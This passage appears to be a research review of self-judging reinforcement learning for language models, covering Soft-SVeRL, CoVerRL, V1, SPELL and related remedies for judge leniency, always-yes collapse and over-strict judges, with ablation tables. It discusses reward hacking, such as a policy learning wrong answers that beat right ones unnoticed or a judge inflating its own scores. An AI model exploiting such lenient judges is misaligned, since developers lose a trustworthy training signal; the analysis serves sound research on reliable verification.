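Under the live-judge procedure, the IFEval score of Dash and colleagues' policy dropped from 73.9% to 55.1%. They then added three safeguards to the procedure and called the protected version Soft-SVeRL.

One safeguard is to have the judge answer each checklist question several times and pass an item only if at least 75% of the votes are "Yes". That means three out of three votes, or six out of eight. A response that passes every item earns a reward of 1. Any other response earns the share of items it passed, multiplied by a constant that sets the value of partial credit.

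Voting removes random variation but not bias, and extra votes make a lenient judge's mistakes more certain. Suppose a judge answers "Yes" 30% of the time when a response breaks some requirement. The response passes 2.7% of the time if all three of three votes must be "Yes", and 1.1% of the time if at least six of eight must be. With a judge that answers "Yes" 90% of the time, those rates rise to 73% and 96%.

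Another safeguard trains the judge directly. The model reads a response and one checklist question, and earns a reward if its verdict matches a label. Some training examples come from a fixed set with known answers, which Dash and colleagues call gold examples. The rest are the policy's own recent responses, which the program labels by the judge's votes: satisfied if at least 75% are "Yes", unsatisfied if at most 37.5% are, and discarded in between. These replayed examples show the judge the kinds of response it currently has to grade. But they cannot correct a confident mistake, because only the gold examples add outside information. A violation that gets eight "Yes" votes enters the training data as a satisfied requirement.

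The last safeguard is a penalty on "Yes" votes. The program takes the responses that failed at least one item, picks out every item that received any "Yes" vote, and lowers the probability of "Yes" on those items. The full objective is

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \mathcal{J}_{\text{gen}}(\theta) + \lambda_v\, \mathcal{J}_{\text{ver}}(\theta) - \lambda_p\, \mathcal{J}_{\text{part}}(\theta)$$

where $\mathcal{J}_{\text{gen}}$ is the usual objective for responses, $\mathcal{J}_{\text{ver}}$ is the judge's agreement with its labels, $\mathcal{J}_{\text{part}}$ is the rate of "Yes" votes on the selected items, and the two $\lambda$s are weights.

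### The idea behind the penalty

The penalty comes from asking how a judge should change so that known good responses become more likely. If a penalty of strength $\beta$ holds the policy near a reference model, the best policy for a judge with scores $R$ gives a good response $y^+$ the log-probability

$$\log \pi^*(y^+ \mid x) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x) + \frac{R(x,y^+)}{\beta} - \log Z(x)$$

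The term $Z(x)$ adds up the contributions of all possible responses, so it grows when the judge scores the policy's typical responses more generously. The direction that makes good responses more likely is therefore

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\Bigl(\mathbb{E}_{\text{good}}[\nabla R] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}[\nabla R]\Bigr)$$

If a judge raises every score by the same amount, the two terms cancel and it gains nothing. The "Yes" penalty is a rough version of the second term. It uses the current policy in place of the ideal one, and it leaves out responses that passed every item, since lowering their scores would discourage real successes. The penalty is also the judge term from the product-rule formula with its sign reversed, so the update lowers some of the scores of the policy's answers instead of raising them.

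The selection rule has two weaknesses. First, it uses the judge's own votes to determine which responses failed. If the judge approved every item of every response, there would be no votes to penalise, so the penalty can slow a drift towards always-yes collapse but cannot reverse a complete one. Second, the penalty also lowers some correct votes. If a response meets five of six requirements and the judge votes correctly on all six, the rule selects the five correct approvals for the penalty.

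### What the ablations establish

Dash and colleagues trained several versions for 100 steps each, starting from an IFEval score of 73.89%.

| Version | IFEval | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Gold examples, three votes, penalty weight 0.5 | 74.77% | 0.88 points |
| Gold examples, three votes, penalty weight 0.1 | 75.56% | 1.67 points |
| Gold and replayed examples, three votes | 76.27% | 2.38 points |
| Gold and replayed examples, eight votes | 77.02% | 3.13 points |

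The full recipe probably does improve the policy, but the table gives little evidence about which part is responsible. Neighbouring rows differ by less than one point, while a score of about 75% on IFEval's 541 prompts has a standard error of about 1.9 points. Using the same prompts for every version makes the comparisons somewhat more precise than that. Dash and colleagues also tried several learning rates and reported the best run for each setting, which can make noise look like a small gain. The last gain also takes more compute. With eight responses per prompt and six checklist items, going from three votes to eight raises the number of verdicts per prompt from 144 to 384.

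The penalty's role is the least certain. Dash and colleagues do not describe any of the four versions as a run without it. The smaller weight did better in the only direct comparison, so a weight of zero might have done better still. They argue that training the judge on labels does not fully remove the incentive to inflate. Testing that claim requires a run with the gold and replayed examples but no penalty, and a count of the violations the judge approves.

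Soft-SVeRL was also tested for only 100 steps, while Dash and colleagues demonstrated the collapse it is meant to prevent over 400. Even with all the safeguards, self-judging trailed a separate judge. A policy trained with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge reached 82.41% by step 200, using a single vote per item and no judge training. That run was twice as long and its judge was much larger, so the gap of 5.4 points does not measure the effect of self-judging alone. On this evidence, a trainer who has access to a stronger judge has little reason to use Soft-SVeRL. Anyone without such a judge will still need the gold examples, and the paper doesn't state how many it used.

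### Why a longer checklist does not cure leniency

A checklist alone was a weak safeguard against inflation with the 20B judge. Compared with verdicts on whole responses, it did little to reduce wrong approvals, even though narrow questions leave less room for a vague good impression. It mainly stopped the judge from rejecting good work.

Even the fall in wrong rejections depends partly on how a wrong rejection is defined, because the rule-checking program ignores meaning. In an example from Dash and colleagues, a prompt asks for two science fiction books and the closing words "Happy Reading!" A response naming *1984* and *Brave New World* passes the program's checks. A judge reading the whole response may classify these as political novels and reject it, and the comparison counts this rejection as an error.

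The effect of adding items follows from the judge's accuracy on single requirements: it approves 87.3% of those that a response meets and rejects 71.7% of those that it breaks. If a response truly meets a share $m$ of its requirements, the judge's average checklist score is

$$(1 - 0.717) + (0.873 + 0.717 - 1)\,m = 0.283 + 0.590\,m$$

For a response that meets five out of every six requirements, this gives 0.775. A longer checklist does not change this value and only makes the judge's scores vary less around it. If the judge's errors on different items are independent, the standard deviation is about 0.15 with 6 items and 0.05 with 60. The spread shrinks less if the errors are correlated, as they may well be when one judge reads one response.

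Dash and colleagues prove a general form of this result. They compare the judge's score with a strict standard that gives incomplete responses zero. Under this standard, the near-miss above has a squared error of at least $0.775^2 = 0.60$, however long the checklist is. When the same judge gives a single verdict instead, it approves a failing response 33.8% of the time, so the expected squared error is 0.338. The checklist is therefore less accurate than a single verdict for near-misses.

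Partial credit can still be a usable reward. GRPO subtracts the group's average, so the constant 0.283 drops out, and the remaining score still ranks a response that meets five requirements above one that meets three. Uneven leniency causes the damage. If a judge never detects a forbidden word, a response that contains the word scores as high as one that avoids it, whether the checklist has 3 items or 30. Training then does not discourage the word, and will favour it if using it makes the other requirements easier to meet.

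In training, the checklist helped only the weaker of two judges that were separate from the policy. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, the policy reached 84.20% using checklists and 80.80% using verdicts on whole responses. With GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 85.00% and 85.58%. Dash and colleagues did not compare the two methods for self-judging, where the policy collapsed despite the checklist.

### A judge that rejects everything

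Training the judge can also make it so strict that it rejects almost every answer. In *CoVerRL*, Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026) combined majority-vote labels with an existing method that teaches one model to check its answer and revise it if the check fails. With Llama-3.2-3B, the judge came to approve almost no right answers and reject nearly 100% of wrong ones. Accuracy after revision fell from about 45% to almost zero, and the accuracy of first attempts then collapsed too.

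Pan and colleagues attribute the failure to imbalanced training data. Solutions that reach the majority answer tend to resemble one another, while wrong solutions vary widely, so the judge learns much more about what to reject than about what to accept. Having more examples of one label than the other makes this worse. If 80% of the judge's training examples are labeled "wrong", it can earn 80% of the available reward by rejecting everything. If the two labels are equally common, giving the same verdict every time earns only 50%, and the judge has to tell the two kinds of solution apart to earn more.

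CoVerRL uses no answer key and trains the model on equal numbers of verdicts about likely right and likely wrong answers. For each problem, the policy writes 32 solutions and the program finds the most common answer. The same model then judges up to eight of the solutions that gave this answer, and the program drops the problem unless most of the verdicts are favourable. On the remaining problems, the model is rewarded for approving the most common answer and for rejecting the least common one. It also learns to revise solutions it has rejected.

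GRPO adds a further balancing effect. If $p$ is the probability that the judge approves an answer, the strength of the update to that verdict is proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. For a judge that approves majority answers 90% of the time and rare answers 60% of the time, the strengths are 0.30 and 0.49, so training corrects the mistaken approvals more strongly. When the judge is too strict, training corrects the mistaken rejections more strongly instead. The effect disappears if the judge gives the same verdict every time, so balance is better at preventing a collapse than at repairing one.

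Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy in judging solutions to MATH500 problems rose from 54.0% to 86.5%. With revisions allowed, it averaged 45.8% on four benchmarks, compared with 41.1% for plain majority voting. Training the judge was necessary to beat voting. When Pan and colleagues left judging out of the updates for a smaller Qwen3 model, its MATH500 score on first attempts was 64.6%, compared with 65.1% for voting alone and 69.0% for the full method.

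But the judge remained lenient. For the Qwen3 model, the share of wrong answers it filtered out rose from about 22% to only nearly 50%. When the most common answer is wrong, the vote also labels it "correct", and the judge has no other source of correction. The method still works because the most common answers were right about 70–75% of the time at the outset, so the judge can learn what sound solutions look like and apply this to problems where the most common answer is wrong. On problems that a policy mostly gets wrong, the same procedure would train the judge on mostly wrong labels.

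The evidence that balance solves the problem is also incomplete, because CoVerRL differs from the method that collapsed in both its data and its training algorithm. It uses GRPO instead of PPO, an older method. Changing the data and the algorithm one at a time would show which mattered.

Chen and colleagues used an answer key to train judges on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, and the judges did not collapse, which gives some support for balancing the data. They balanced it because a policy's solutions are mostly wrong early in training and mostly right later, and they dropped problems that the policy never solved. Training a model only to judge also made it about as good at solving problems as training it only to solve them. Across six maths benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 38.4% after judge training and 38.9% after ordinary training, and its solutions were about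 a quarter as long after judge training. A trainer with an answer key can therefore use it to train the judge without making the policy much worse at solving problems. But no policy in this experiment learned from the judge's verdicts, so the experiment did not test the judges against a policy that was learning to fool them.

Reasoning matters as well as balance. When Pan and colleagues switched off the smaller Qwen3 model's extended reasoning, its output shrank from over 500 tokens to almost none within 100 steps, and its checks merely stated that the answer was correct or wrong. It judged much less accurately than the version that reasoned.

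### Empty programs and pairs of solutions

When a model is trained to both write and judge, judging can also become easier because the writing gets worse. *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains Qwen3-4B both to write programs and to compare pairs of them. It warns of a loop in which the policy starts to write empty or obviously broken programs and the judge earns reward for correctly scoring them near zero. To prevent this, *V1* trains the judge only on pairs that contain at least one correct program, so the judge earns nothing for scoring two empty programs.

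Singh and colleagues describe the loop but don't measure it, and how it would start is less clear. In their objective, the policy's reward depends only on whether its program passes the tests, so an empty program earns zero even if it is easy to judge. Any pressure toward easily judged programs would have to come through the shared weights, as a side effect of training the judge. The rule is therefore a sensible precaution, but its benefit is uncertain.

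They also designed the judge's reward to discourage noncommittal scores. The judge gives each program a score $v_i$ between 0 and 1, the tests give the true value $y_i$ of 0 or 1, and the reward for a pair is

$$r = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i \in \{A,B\}} \mathbf{1}\bigl[\,|v_i - y_i| \le 0.2\,\bigr]\,\bigl(1 - |v_i - y_i|\bigr)$$

The cut-off at 0.2 ensures that a judge gets no reward for scoring every program 0.5, a strategy that would otherwise guarantee half the reward.

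Comparing answers in pairs also keeps the average reward from inflating. A judge that scores answers one at a time can give them all high marks. In one example from Singh and colleagues, an untrained judge gave 12 out of 16 programs the maximum score and picked one that was too slow to pass the tests. When a judge compares two answers, one wins and the other loses, so the average win rate stays at 50% however lenient the judge becomes. A policy could still learn to write wrong answers that beat right ones, and anyone watching the average reward would not see this happen.

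Compared with training the policy alone, 150 steps of training on pairs raised the share of problems solved on the first attempt by 2.7 to 8.7 percentage points on three programming benchmarks. The reward for both roles came from tests supplied with each problem. The experiment shows how to train a better judge when outside labels are plentiful, but not whether that judge could replace those labels.

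### A rule check or a vote

Yang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *SPELL*, removed the need for an answer key by having the model write one. The policy reads a few documents and produces a question with a reference answer. It then has to answer the question from a larger set of documents that includes distracting ones. Finally, it judges eight times whether each response means the same as the reference answer. The reward is the higher of two results:

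$$r = \max(\text{rule check},\ \text{majority vote})$$

The rule check gives 1 if the reference answer appears word for word in the response. The vote is meant to accept correct answers that are worded differently.

Taking the higher of the two results reduces wrong rejections but increases wrong approvals. Suppose the rule check passes 70% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, the vote passes 90% and 10%, and their errors are independent. Together they pass 97% of right answers and 14.5% of wrong ones. This gap of 82.5 points is larger than either achieves alone, so the combination is reasonable while both are fairly accurate. But a rejection by the rule check can't cancel an approval by the vote, so if the judge came to approve everything, every response would get a reward of 1.

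Yang and colleagues protect against inflation through how they train the judge. They reward each verdict that matches the majority of the judge's own verdicts, which by itself would only make the judge more consistent. They therefore keep the cases where the majority agrees with the rule check and limit the number where it does not. They also reward the question writer most when the policy succeeds about half the time, and not at all when it succeeds every time, as it would if the judge came to say yes to every answer.

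Removing the parts one at a time gave these average scores for Qwen2.5-7B on tests of long-document reading:

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 38.2% |
| Full method | 47.2% |
| Judge left out of the updates | 46.8% |
| One verdict instead of eight | 46.6% |
| No filter for agreement with the rule check | 45.7% |
| No judge, rule check only | 44.0% |

The judge was useful, but leaving it out of the training updates lowered the score by only 0.4 points. Training it without the agreement filter gave worse results than not training it, which is good evidence that a judge can deteriorate by learning from its own majority. When Yang and colleagues replaced the rule check with verdicts from a separate 120-billion-parameter model, the average score stayed at 47.2%, and removing the self-judge then lowered it by only half a point.

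The model wrote the reference answer, so the rule check is not strictly an outside label. If that answer is wrong, the check rewards responses that repeat the mistake. The arrangement probably works because the question writer has an easier job. It sees only a few documents and chooses a question it can answer from them. Self-written references should be less reliable for tasks without this advantage, such as hard maths.

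### Self-judging in large systems

The Chinese company Moonshot AI also used checkable tasks to keep a judge accurate on other tasks when it trained Kimi K2, a large model released in 2025. Yang and colleagues note the similarity to their own method. On open-ended tasks, Kimi K2 compares its own responses against written criteria, and these comparisons supply the reward. Moonshot keeps training the judge on tasks whose results a program can verify, hoping this will also improve the judge's verdicts on writing and conversation.

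That hope depends on judging skill carrying over from one kind of task to another. Pan and colleagues found some carry-over within maths, where their Llama judge, trained on its own solutions, improved from 58.6% to 70.0% on a public test of judging other models' work. Moving from maths to essays is a much bigger step, and a judge that has learned to redo calculations may have learned nothing about whether an essay is good.

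DeepSeek's DeepSeekMath-V2, also from 2025, relies on human grades instead. It writes mathematical proofs, which can't be judged by their final answers alone. Experts graded a set of proofs, and DeepSeek trained a judge to reproduce their grades. A judge trained only on grades could correctly give a bad proof a low mark but report a fault that isn't there, so DeepSeek added a second judge, called a meta-verifier, to check whether the reported faults are real. The policy also grades its own proofs and earns part of its reward for grading them accurately, as measured by the judge trained on human grades. Calling a bad proof good therefore lowers its reward.

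Both systems show that developers can run such arrangements at scale. It is harder to tell from a finished model how much the checkable tasks or the expert grades contributed, because its training included many other things.

In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) tried the meta-verifier idea in a smaller setting. A Qwen3-8B model wrote solutions to hard maths problems, and a judge criticised them for up to 20 rounds of revision. Adding a meta-verifier to the judge's training had little effect. They did not have DeepSeek's meta-verifier and used GPT-5.2 instead, so the result is only weak evidence about DeepSeek's system.

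Reference solutions worked better. Wu and Raghunathan showed one copy of the judge a correct solution, which makes mistakes easier to find, and trained a second copy to give the same criticism without seeing it. The second copy roughly doubled the policy's final accuracy compared with an untrained judge. When the two judges approved solutions at the same rate, the trained judge's approvals were three to five times as likely to be right. With the untrained judge, scores rose over successive rounds of revision but accuracy did not improve, so revision can produce a form of inflation even without weight updates.

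When the policy was then trained with this judge's criticism, the reward still came from the true answer. A persuasive solution can't change that reward, so there was much less for the judge to get wrong. In that setting, the better judge improved the policy's first attempts only slightly, with 31.2% right compared with 29.8% when the policy criticised itself.

### Comparing the remedies

The table includes the method Rentschler and Roberts used in their GSM8K experiments, where they added true answers to the judge's prompt on a small share of problems.

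| Remedy | Outside labels in training | What it addresses | Extent of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-SVeRL (Dash and colleagues) | A fixed set of labelled verdicts | Always-yes collapse | 100 steps, one model |
| Balanced judge training (Pan and colleagues) | None | A judge that rejects everything | Two passes through a maths training set, three models |
| Balanced judge training (Chen and colleagues) | An answer for every problem | Poor judging | 1,000 steps, three models, verdicts not used as the policy's reward |
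| Pairs with a correct program (Singh and colleagues) | Tests for every problem | Empty programs | 150 steps, one model |
| Agreement with a rule check (Yang and colleagues) | None, but the model writes reference answers from documents | A judge that learns from its own mistakes | Full method on 12 models, filter tested on one |
| True answers on 1% of problems (Rentschler and Roberts) | About one answer per update | Late loss of accuracy | An extended run, one model |

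The last row is the strongest result for the number of labels it uses, because the same procedure collapsed when run without labels. Soft-SVeRL includes a similar comparison, but its protected runs stopped much earlier than the unprotected one. The methods that use no labels in training depend on a policy that is already right most of the time or on documents that contain the answers. Having the judge commit to an answer first also requires no labels, but it fails when the judge and the policy make the same mistake. Pooling the votes of several policies requires none either, but it fails when all the policies make the same mistake.

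Researchers used labels even when developing the label-free methods. Pan and colleagues loosened a limit on the size of each update, which raised their method's score on MATH500 from 66.8% to 69.0%. The same change made plain majority voting collapse. They could see both effects because they had the true answers. Singh and colleagues kept the saved version of each model that was most accurate on validation problems. Someone training a model on a task with no labels would have to take such settings from other tasks and hope that they still worked.

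Checking a run takes far fewer labels than training on labels does. With 100 wrong answers, a trainer can estimate a false-positive rate of 20% to within about 8 points, which is enough to notice a rise to 40%. If the policy is right half the time, finding 100 wrong answers means labelling about 200. Ten checks would take about 2,000 labels, fewer than the 5,473 problems in Wang's GSM8K training set. For essays or engineering designs, each label might take an expert an hour, and experts may disagree about which answers are wrong.
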